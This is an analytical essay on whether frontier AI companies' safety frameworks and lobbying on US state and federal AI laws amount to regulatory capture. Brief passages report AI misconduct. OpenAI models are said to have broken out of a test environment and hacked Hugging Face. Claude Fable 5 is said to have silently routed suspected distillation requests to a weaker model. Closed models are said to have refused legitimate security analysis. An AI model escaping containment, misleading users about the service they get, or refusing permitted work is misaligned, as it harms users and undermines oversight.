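# Frontier AI developers as a regulatory coalition: whether safety commitments give companies influence over AI law

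## Safety commitments, AI laws and the meaning of regulatory capture

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have published documents describing how they will handle severe risks from those models. American states have since begun to require such documents by law, and the companies have taken part in the debate over those laws. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is a clear example. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September 2023. No law required the policy, and in *Responsible Capability Scaling* the company wrote that it would like all frontier developers to adopt similar ones. Two years later, California legislators were considering SB 53, a bill that would require large developers to write, publish and follow such a document. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on 8 September, saying the requirements would "formalize practices"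 that Anthropic and many of its competitors already followed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

People disagree about whether a company in this position improves the law or shapes it to serve its own interests, partly because they use the same words for different things.

### Frameworks, promises and thresholds

A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Legislators need a measurable definition, and in SB 53 they chose computing power. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier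 developer" with heavier duties. A cutoff of this kind, whether based on training compute, spending or revenue, is a *coverage threshold*. A startup above the compute threshold and below the revenue threshold must still publish basic information about each new model and report critical safety incidents, but it does not have to write a framework.

Small changes in a threshold can change which developers a law covers. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California figure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites public estimates from the research group Epoch AI that in May 2026 three models, from OpenAI and xAI, exceeded 10^26 operations and about fifteen more fell between the two thresholds. These counts are probably incomplete. No Anthropic model is among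 the three, yet Anthropic has published a framework to comply with the California law.

A *safety framework* is a published document that states which severe risks a company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. In its original policy, Anthropic committed to stop training more powerful models, or to delay releasing them, if its safety procedures fell behind. SB 53 requires large developers' frameworks to cover ten topics, including danger thresholds, protective measures, the use of outside assessors and protection of the trained model against theft. The developer still chooses the thresholds. It must comply with the framework it publishes, but it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

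A *voluntary commitment* is a promise about safety that no law requires the company to make or keep. Anthropic's policy was one in 2023, and so were the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 20 AI companies signed in May 2024. A statute like SB 53 turns part of such a promise into a legal duty and leaves the rest voluntary. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law and said that its older policy would remain as a voluntary one that in places exceeds or differs from the legal requirements. The law requires Anthropic to comply with the framework. A promise that appears only in the voluntary policy has weaker legal backing, although the statute forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

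*Federal preemption* occurs when a federal law overrides state laws. Congress can set a ceiling, which bars states from passing stricter rules, or a floor, which overrides only weaker state laws. Anthropic wrote in its endorsement of SB 53 that it preferred a federal standard to a patchwork of state rules, and it repeated this position after the bill became law.

### Stigler's theory

Discussions of regulatory capture usually start with "The Theory of Economic Regulation", a 1971 article by the American economist George Stigler, although the phrase doesn't appear in it. Stigler claimed that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and run mainly for its benefit. His article is the best-known statement of economists' suspicion of regulated industries.

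Carrigan and Coglianese explain in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler treated regulation as a product that politicians supply and businesses try to buy. The state has a power to compel that companies lack, and an industry can seek to have that power used in four ways: to pay subsidies, to control who may enter the market, to hold back substitute products or help complementary ones, and to fix prices. Subsidies attract newcomers, with whom the industry usually has to share the money, while a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms. The barrier may be explicit, such as a rule that a new airline needs a regulator's approval, or it may be a clause that exempts existing firms from a new requirement.

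Stigler argues that politicians go along with this because the costs and benefits fall unevenly. A single voter loses little from any one rule and has little reason to study it, while a firm with a lot at stake will study it closely and can offer politicians campaign contributions, help with fund-raising and jobs for party members.

Stigler's evidence only weakly supported his claim. He compared American states' limits on the size and weight of trucks in the 1930s and found stricter limits where railroads ran shorter routes, on which trucks competed with them most. He also found that larger occupations tended to obtain licensing earlier, in a comparison that included dentists and embalmers, but he called those results "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese relay an objection from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter that states with long rail routes may simply have fewer people per square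 mile, so heavy trucks endanger fewer of them. A legislature that cared only about the public could therefore have written the same limits. Similarly, if an AI safety law suits both a company and the public, the fact that it matches the company's wishes is no evidence of whose interests moved the legislature.

Later events also fit the theory poorly. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, removing barriers that the theory predicted incumbents would defend. In the same era, it adopted environmental and consumer rules that industry had fought. Carrigan and Coglianese also point out that Stigler assumed a conflict between private and public interests without establishing one. A rule can serve both, at least compared with having no rule.

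Sam Peltzman, who put Stigler's theory into mathematical form in 1976, later offered a milder version. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule may improve health or safety on balance and still give large firms an advantage. Drug makers in the United States must prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, which is far easier for an established company than for a small one. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their administrative costs led many smaller banks to leave the business. This version is more useful for AI safety law because it doesn't assume that companies are insincere or that the rules are bad.

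### The broader definition

The firms in Stigler's model want more regulation, at least of the kind that hurts newcomers. Many other firms want less, and scholars have widened the idea of capture to include them. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a study based on interviews with AI policy experts, Wei, Ezell and colleagues define capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. This definition covers both too much regulation and too little. A licensing scheme that shuts out startups can qualify, and so can a weak statute, an exemption written for a few companies, lax enforcement, or the absence of any law. Anyone who alleges capture therefore has to say which outcome they object to, because too much law and too little may need opposite remedies.

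Regulatory capture requires both industry influence and a poor law. A poor law written without industry influence is an ordinary policy failure, and a good law that companies persuaded legislators to write shows influence but not capture. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as unavoidable and even desirable, since companies have technical knowledge that governments lack. They are also wary of some accusations of capture, particularly those that appear to serve the interests of the businesses making them.

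In California, company practice fairly clearly served as a model. The legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers were reporting consistently and fully enough to protect the public. This does not show that Anthropic's endorsement changed the bill or its chances. An analysis for the California State Assembly traces SB 53 to the recommendations of an expert working group that Newsom had convened after vetoing an earlier bill, SB 1047. The legislature also did not copy Anthropic's text. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, whereas SB 53 covers risks of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

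Even proof that companies strongly influenced a law would leave open whether the public is worse off. In Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), the reporter Rebecca Kern says that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. If so, the companies had influence in those states, but whether it harmed the public depends heavily on what the laws are compared with. In California, SB 53 adds enforceable duties where there would otherwise be no law, but the Assembly analysis describes it as "much narrower" than SB 1047 and "very light-touch". Someone who believes that SB 1047 would have prevented serious harm at a bearable cost has grounds to call SB 53 a loss, while someone who thought SB 1047 unworkable does not. Experts also lack a shared standard for judging such laws. Those interviewed by Wei and colleagues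 named 14 different goals that AI regulation ought to serve.

### The laws and bills

Nine texts come up repeatedly in the debate, here in order of their first decisive date:

- **EU AI Act** (enacted June 2024): European law with special duties for the most powerful general-purpose models.
- **California SB 1047** (vetoed September 2024): would have bound developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors.
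- **New York RAISE Act** (passed June 2025, signed December 2025): requires safety frameworks and incident reports.
- **EU Code of Practice** (published July 2025): a voluntary document detailing how companies can meet the AI Act's duties.
- **California SB 53** (signed 29 September 2025, in force 1 January 2026): requires large developers to publish and follow frameworks.
- **Massachusetts S. 2630** (still a bill in June 2026): close to SB 53 in content and coverage.
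- **Great American AI Act** (discussion draft, 4 June 2026): federal framework and audit duties, with a three-year override of some state laws.
- **Illinois SB 315** (signed 6 July 2026, in force 1 January 2027): adds yearly independent audits.
- **FRONTIER Act** (introduced 23 July 2026): a separate federal bill on frontier safety.

CSIS compared most of the state and European texts as they stood in June 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law as the third state law of this type and the first to require independent audits. The audit and framework duties do not begin until 1 January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

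In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*, 2026). The FRONTIER Act came out of that draft (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026) and remains unsettled. As of 1 December, Obernolte had not agreed to a rewrite by Trahan that would override only weaker state laws (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

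### Three positions

Anthropic and others believe that companies with working safety practices can help legislators write sound rules, and that binding rules stop any developer from quietly dropping those practices under competitive pressure. Anthropic also stands to gain, since it already pays for the practices and a law requiring them would make its rivals pay too.

Others hold that established companies use safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that dominant technology firms promote standards that match their own internal practices, knowing that companies with fewer resources or different systems will struggle to comply. Dickinson, a law professor, opposes most technology-specific legislation, and his detailed example is California's 2018 privacy law, so the argument still needs testing against frontier AI statutes.

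The third view is that voluntary safety work and the modest laws modelled on it benefit the companies by preventing stricter laws. CSIS found that state bills close to existing industry practice passed while the most demanding ones failed. That pattern fits the third view, but it would also appear if legislators had thought the demanding bills were bad.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. The charge that the rules protect incumbents depends on whether they cost competitors more than they cost the companies asking for them, and on whether the coverage thresholds exempt the firms most likely to become rivals. The case for binding law is weaker if companies keep their voluntary promises even when doing so is expensive. It is unclear whether a reputation for safety makes legislators more willing to listen to a company, and whether frontier developers want the same laws. It is also hard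 to tell what legislators would have done without the companies. Wei and colleagues note that most information about industry influence is not public, and a legislator who already agreed with a company may have much the same voting record as one the company persuaded.

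## The view that safety-focused companies can improve the law

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes that a careful company can pull the rest of its industry along with it, and calls this the "Race to the Top". Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes it as the theory that led to Anthropic's founding. The company would publish safety techniques that others could adopt. It would attract talented staff with responsible practices, which rivals would then have to match, and its public analyses of risk would help society oversee the industry. Applied to legislation, the argument has four steps:

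1. A company at the frontier adopts a safeguard and stays competitive, which shows that the safeguard is affordable.
2. Rivals copy it, because employees and customers start to expect it.
3. Legislators can then require it, since they can point to companies that already do it.
4. The law removes the advantage that a company could gain by dropping it.

Amodei attributes the copying mainly to recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

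Embedded evaluators are a recent example. In September, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check whether the company follows its own safety practices. He also called on governments to require the same of other frontier developers. *Experts doubtful if AI race can be slowed down* (Das, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that "we will do the same". By the end of November, Amodei had included embedded evaluators among five principles he proposed for legislation.

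Safety frameworks have gone through all four steps. CSIS found the same core elements in the voluntary commitments and the laws it compared: a framework, public disclosure of it, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

### Why a company would want its own promises imposed on everyone

A small example with invented numbers shows the logic. Two developers each decide whether to run safety tests before releasing a model. The tests cost 5. A developer that skips them while its rival tests reaches the market first and takes 8 of business from the rival. Each untested model also costs both companies 6 on average, through accidents and lost public trust. One developer's results are then:

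| | Rival tests | Rival skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer tests** | −5 | −19 |
| **Developer skips** | +2 | −12 |

Each developer does better by skipping safety testing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore skip it and end up at −12, when they would have ended up at −5 if both had tested. Since each would gain by breaking a mutual promise to test, a promise doesn't solve the problem, but a law requiring both to test does. A company can want such a law both for the public's sake and for its own.

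With the same numbers, if one company already tests and the other doesn't, the law moves the first from −19 to −5 and the second from +2 to −5. Outsiders are suspicious because a conscientious company would support that law, but so would a company that only wanted to hurt its rival.

Anthropic's public reasons follow this logic. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic warned that without the law, developers of increasingly powerful models might "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. Amodei had similarly written in a newspaper article that June that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already disclosing their safety policies, but that their incentive to do so might change as models grew more powerful, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*. In December 2025, Anthropic said the law meant that such commitments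 "can't be abandoned quietly later", as Wu (2025) reported in *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law*.

SB 53 prevents developers from quietly weakening their safety frameworks, but it still allows a company under enough pressure to weaken its framework openly.

### Anthropic's case for stricter laws over time

Anthropic liked SB 53 partly because it relied on disclosure rather than what the company called the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei writes that disclosure came first because it was unclear in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. He argues that a detailed law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers, whereas disclosure would produce the evidence for a better law later.

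By June 2026, Amodei thought the evidence now existed, citing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. He wanted governments to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft, with mandatory testing and the power to keep unsafe models off the market. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "self-assessment is not enough" and proposed requiring each large developer to hire an independent evaluator, who would publish a review of the developer's risk report.

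Anthropic also pressed states for stricter laws. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state and local government relations, told WIRED in July that transparency and self-reporting were "no longer sufficient" for the most powerful systems, and that the company was asking states for tougher rules than those of 2025. On this approach, each state law should require more than the one before it. When the Massachusetts Senate passed an economic development bill with AI safety provisions, Fernandez wrote that it "raises the bar", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

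### OpenAI's "reverse federalism"

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants states to pass laws that mirror one another until they amount to a national standard, which Congress can then adopt. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) lists the parts he considers essential: a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He warns that further requirements could lead to "policy creep" and a patchwork of rules that would be hard to enforce and would divert developers' resources from safety. He would also leave highly technical reviews to federal experts, who have access to classified information.

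Lehane has been open about OpenAI's interest in uniform state laws. In Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, a May 2026 interview, he said that large Democratic states were going to regulate anyway and that the question was "what kind" of regulation they would choose. He modelled the plan on the technology industry's campaign for near-identical state privacy laws, which privacy advocates widely saw as giveaways to the industry. OpenAI had sought uniformity before, when it asked California, in a letter quoted by PYMNTS, to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a parallel framework such as the EU Code of Practice.

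Anthropic and OpenAI both backed the Illinois law, so their theories can lead them to support the same bill. The theories conflict when a state wants to go further than earlier states have. Anthropic would count that as progress, while OpenAI would ask whether the addition breaks the common template. In Massachusetts, Anthropic supported the AI provisions, but OpenAI and Google opposed them. Anthropic's and OpenAI's federal proposals differ in a similar way. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) notes that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release, whereas Anthropic's plan would let the government block one.

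The theories also imply different routes to a federal law. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) examines how Congress dealt with earlier technologies and concludes that it is most likely to act when supporters of regulation can strike a deal with an industry that fears multiplying state requirements more than any single federal rule. If that holds for AI, increasingly strict and varied state laws would put pressure on the industry to accept a strong federal one. State laws that matched one another would relieve that pressure, but they would also give Congress a text that several states had already adopted.

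OpenAI has also supported some AI safety legislation. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, whom OpenAI subpoenaed during the fight over SB 53, accuses the company of working to weaken the California and New York laws. Yet he told Politico that he had expected OpenAI to oppose audits in Illinois and was pleasantly surprised when it endorsed them. Later in 2026, OpenAI backed further California bills, including one on AI-assisted biological threats, according to Forkast.

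### Expertise and a seat at the table

A separate argument for company involvement is that legislators can't write workable rules without people who have tested these models. Amodei notes that regulators often lack the information to judge complicated tradeoffs, so their rules can be both burdensome and ineffective. Writing good rules requires knowing which tests reveal a dangerous ability and how long they take, and much of that knowledge is inside the companies. Anthropic was showing congressional offices a draft of a federal AI safety bill as late as September 2026. After the draft leaked the next month, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, defended the decision to write it, saying that federal policymakers had wanted to see what the company's ideas would look like as a bill. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Cimino's statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand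 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

Developers' technical knowledge is a good reason to consult them, but a weaker one for letting them draft the rules. A developer knows what a test costs, but it also gains if legislators overestimate that cost. A legislator without technical staff can't easily tell whether a company calls a mandate unworkable for technical reasons or commercial ones. If one company already runs the test, its rivals will find it harder to claim that nobody could.

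Some people who worry about AI risk also make the "seat at the table" argument, which is that officials listen to large developers more than to activists, so it is better if at least one large developer takes safety seriously. Lehane says OpenAI's lobbyists had particular success through the governors of California and New York. Governor Newsom's spokesperson rejected the suggestion, saying no one has "an outsized seat at this table".

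### Whether rivals copy

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published safety frameworks that share features with Anthropic's. Dubach cautions in *Two Anthropics* that large companies facing similar regulatory pressure may have produced similar documents independently. He also argues that rivals have less reason to copy Anthropic as it becomes a stronger competitor for revenue and contracts. Amodei's recruitment story is better evidence of a mechanism, but he has the most to gain from it and doesn't name the practices or the companies. Mowshowitz adds in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may overstate how much a practice mattered to them.

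The embedded evaluators are a clearer case, because Altman's promise followed Amodei's within days and answered it directly. However, a rival's announcement is much easier to copy than the practice behind it. Mowshowitz writes that developers have let evaluators in but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property.

A legislator needs to show that several companies can afford a safeguard, so it may not matter much for lawmaking whether the companies copied it from one another or developed it independently. The difference matters a great deal for Anthropic's larger claim that its existence makes the whole industry safer.

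### Whether a frontier company can ask for rules that would stop it

Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A company that accepts this tradeoff has an obvious reason to avoid rules that would make it lose the lead. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks why Anthropic is "consistently against" regulation that would slow everyone down.

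In November, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei proposed a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). These rules would slow Anthropic too, at a time when it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei also said that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

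There are limits to what Anthropic will ask for. Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large and he thinks safe development is possible. The company also wants the federal government, but not the states, to have the power to block a model. When the Trump administration used export controls against Anthropic's two most powerful models in June 2026, the company objected that blocking should happen only through a fair and transparent evaluation. This objection is compatible with supporting a blocking power, but it doesn't show how Anthropic would react if a fair process went against it.

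### The pull of profit

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei means what he says but still distrusts the proposals. He notes that Anthropic was ahead commercially and that Amodei, its chief executive, was not worried enough to delay going public. Karpf expects the company to revise its proposals whenever they get in its way. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. If investors in Anthropic fund salaries that match the company's, he argues, the evaluators depend on those investors, and if the pay is much lower, they will eventually apply for jobs at the company. He adds that bank supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it.

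The usual reply is that common rules can counter this pressure. If the profit motive influences every company, one that resists it alone loses business to the others, as in the example above, so it does more good by lobbying for a law that binds them all than by restraining only itself. Karpf himself says that regulation shapes what markets reward. He accuses Amodei of trusting the industry to regulate itself, but Amodei wrote in the November essay that no one should rely on self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

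However, profit can also distort what a company lobbies for, which this reply doesn't account for. Anthropic's leaked bill is the best test so far. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz found that it overrode more state law than the FRONTIER Act did and had weaker enforcement, and he concluded that the company had put its business interests above safety. He also quotes Charlie Bullock, who thought the bill reasonable, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act in key ways. Bullock pointed out that a company could honestly want to limit emergency powers if it did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly. That reason doesn't explain the broader override of state law. On that point, Cimino said Anthropic would rewrite the text to better match its published framework, so the company had privately offered Congress something weaker than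 its public position.

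## The view that safety advocacy protects incumbents from competition

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

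Sacks was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who leads its policy work. Clark had called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to 404 Media, and had urged AI companies to be open about what they were building. Clark found Sacks's attack "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas and had backed SB 53 only because Congress was slow to act. He also replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem".

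Vice President JD Vance had already suggested in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might simply want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

By August 2026 Sacks was attacking a more demanding proposal, Amodei's June call for mandatory safety testing. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle departments that Americans associate with long queues. In remarks reproduced by Freedom Bunker, a partisan site that supports him, he predicted that models would be held up awaiting approval, that China would win as a result, and that the system would become "pure regulatory capture".

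### How safety rules could shut out competitors

The argument starts with the fixed costs of regulation, since audits, lawyers and compliance staff cost a small developer nearly as much as a large one. Suppose these costs come to $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $65 billion a year in August 2026, according to a figure relayed by Kahn (2026) in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*. Anthropic would therefore pay about 0.015% of its revenue, while a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would pay 2%. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) concludes that regulation would benefit only Anthropic and other well-funded incumbents, because newcomers could not afford to comply.

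Amodei answers that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones. Many of the rules it has favoured exempt developers with low revenue or low training costs, and an exempt start-up pays nothing to comply. However, Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the frontier moves quickly, so a threshold that covers only the leading models today will later apply to smaller firms. This is a good objection to thresholds based on training compute, but a weaker one to revenue thresholds, which a company crosses only by becoming bigger.

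An approval queue could hurt newcomers even if the test were free. An established company can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a start-up with one product earns nothing until that product is approved. In a column for Townhall, the conservative commentator Erick Erickson cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. He says Claude wrote most of the column.

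Whether a queue for AI models would have this effect depends on which models have to wait. The best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI data cited in AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. If only the most advanced models had to wait two months, developers of less advanced models could halve that gap. If every model above a fixed level of ability had to wait, the gap would stay the same and the start-up would still run short of cash.

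Rules about releasing models are harder on open-weight developers than on closed ones. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse, add safeguards later or withdraw the model. Ball notes that open-weight developers often cannot monitor use, and cannot guarantee other safeguards because anyone with the weights can remove those safeguards. A closed developer could meet a requirement for such safeguards by changing its software, while an open-weight developer might have to stop releasing weights.

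Finally, critics argue that AI companies create demand for these rules by frightening the public. In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. The Decoder reported that Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Meta, accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into accepting rules that would shut out open-source competitors.

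The claim that companies exaggerate the danger has become less credible, at least for cyberattacks, although a company can still profit from an accurate warning. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). That September, Sacks himself cited the episode as a reason for OpenAI and Anthropic to trade some power for reliability.

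### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle has a theory of how honest advocates and profit-seeking businesses come to support the same law. As a government economist in the 1970s, he expected companies to oppose costly regulations but found that some were afraid of losing them. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the American laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the closures removed their legal competition for a day.

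The Baptists give politicians a respectable public reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers give them money. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle argued that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions could get such a law passed on their own.

In this theory, the Baptists can be sincere and may not even know about the bootleggers. Sincere Baptists are more useful to the bootleggers because they keep checking that officials enforce the law. A safety researcher can therefore be honest and right about the risk while helping to pass a rule that enriches a company.

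Yandle advises looking at the details of a rule, since the profit usually lies there. Bootleggers would not have supported a ban on *drinking* on Sundays, because they would have lost customers. His best example is the 1977 Clean Air Act, which required expensive scrubbers in all new coal-fired power plants, even those that burned clean coal. Most environmental groups welcomed the rule. So did producers of dirty eastern coal, because power companies could no longer avoid the cost of scrubbers by buying cleaner coal from the West.

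Yandle lists other warning signs, including rules that prescribe a particular technology, exemptions for existing producers and special reviews for new ones. SB 53 shows few of them, since it lets developers choose their own safeguards and puts the heaviest duties on the largest. Pre-release testing looks more suspicious because it reviews new products. Amodei's proposal would reduce the advantage for existing models by letting the government reverse releases as well as block them, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

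The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI in an essay section titled "The Baptists and Bootleggers of AI" (Andreessen, 2023), and in a podcast covered by Fortune (2023) he likened AI regulation to the campaign for Prohibition. Anthropic fits the comparison awkwardly because it would have to be both Baptist and bootlegger, making the moral case for regulation and profiting from it. Erickson's column points out that two Anthropic investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, also fund AI safety groups. Erickson sees this as a coordinated campaign, but people who already feared AI might also have chosen to invest in the company that seemed most careful.

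The same theory applies to opponents of regulation. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter technology companies published in July, defends open-weight models. Its signatories include Mozilla and the research group EleutherAI, which have long supported openness, as well as the chip maker Nvidia and Andreessen's investment firm.

### The dispute over Chinese open-weight models

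Open-weight models compete with Anthropic's products on price, and many of the best are Chinese. In June 2026, the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a platform that gives access to many developers' models, all came from Chinese companies, according to Fortune (2026). The next month, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost.

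Anthropic says that Chinese developers have been copying its models through *distillation*, training one model on another's answers. In a 10 June letter to two senators, it accused people linked to Alibaba of holding more than 28.8 million conversations with Claude through almost 25,000 accounts in about six weeks, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*. RANE (2026) reported that the company asked Congress to limit China's access to American computing power and to clarify antitrust rules so that American developers could share information about such copying.

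Some AI researchers argued, as WIRED noted in July, that Anthropic really wanted the government to ban Chinese open-weight models so that the thousands of American businesses using them would have to switch and might buy from Anthropic. Supporters of open models warned in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that even without an explicit ban, treating distillation as theft could restrict open-weight models, including independently developed ones.

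Cesar Fernandez, speaking for Anthropic about its work in the states, told WIRED that the company had not specifically targeted open-source models in any state legislation it endorsed, and that what mattered was a model's capabilities, not how its developer had built it. His response addresses the wording of the state bills but not the company's federal lobbying. A law that treats all models alike can also still be harder on open ones if it requires safeguards that only closed developers can guarantee.

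Amodei addressed the federal question in a statement on Anthropic's website on 27 July. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but wrote that this had "never been my goal". He argued that a ban would also fail to stop terrorists or hostile governments, since they are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips, a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

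All three measures would probably help Anthropic commercially by slowing Chinese rivals or raising their costs. Forkast makes this argument about testing, which a company valued at about $965 billion can easily afford but a small open-source developer may not be able to. Amodei's proposal would exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, so the cost of testing would fall on open-weight developers near the frontier.

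There is good reason to believe the copying itself is real. Just Security describes similar findings by Google, and by Microsoft researchers as early as 2024. Both companies also have money at stake, but Sacks, who does not share Anthropic's interests, said publicly that there was "substantial evidence" that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

Anthropic gave the critics a better example when it released Claude Fable 5 in June. If a request looked like distillation, the model's safeguards sent it to a weaker model without notifying the user, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. Researchers complained that this held back open-source work and misled users. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible.

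### What the critics stand to gain

Nvidia sells more chips when more companies build and run models. Venture capitalists like Andreessen and Sacks gain when start-ups can enter a market cheaply. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) asked whether it was hypocritical of Sacks to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture when he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests. LeCun helped start Meta's open Llama models and worked for the company until the end of 2025, according to TechCentral.ie.

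According to a press report quoted by Techdirt, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that their rivals Anthropic and OpenAI would persuade the White House to adopt tighter restrictions, which could have secured the two companies' lead.

However, commercial interest doesn't fully predict which side a company takes. OpenAI and Google sell mostly closed models, yet both signed the July letter after initially not signing. Meta, whose open models Erickson named as the main target of regulation, released its first closed model in April 2026. The critics also have arguments that don't depend on their commercial interests. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack, closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models it could run itself.

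### Motive and effect

In September, after Amodei called for slower development and Altman agreed, Sacks proposed a test of their motives. "You guys are the frontier," he wrote in a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that if their companies were so worried, they could slow down without anyone's permission and stop asking for rules on competitors far behind them. He added that they already had selfish reasons for caution, since a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits.

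The test depends on the two companies being able to slow down without losing much, because, as Sacks put it, they had a duopoly and claimed that their lead was widening. Kimi K3 suggests that the lead was less secure than that. Either case is a problem for his wider argument, because companies that are pulling ahead have little need for a legal barrier, and companies with competitors close behind would lose a lot by slowing down alone.

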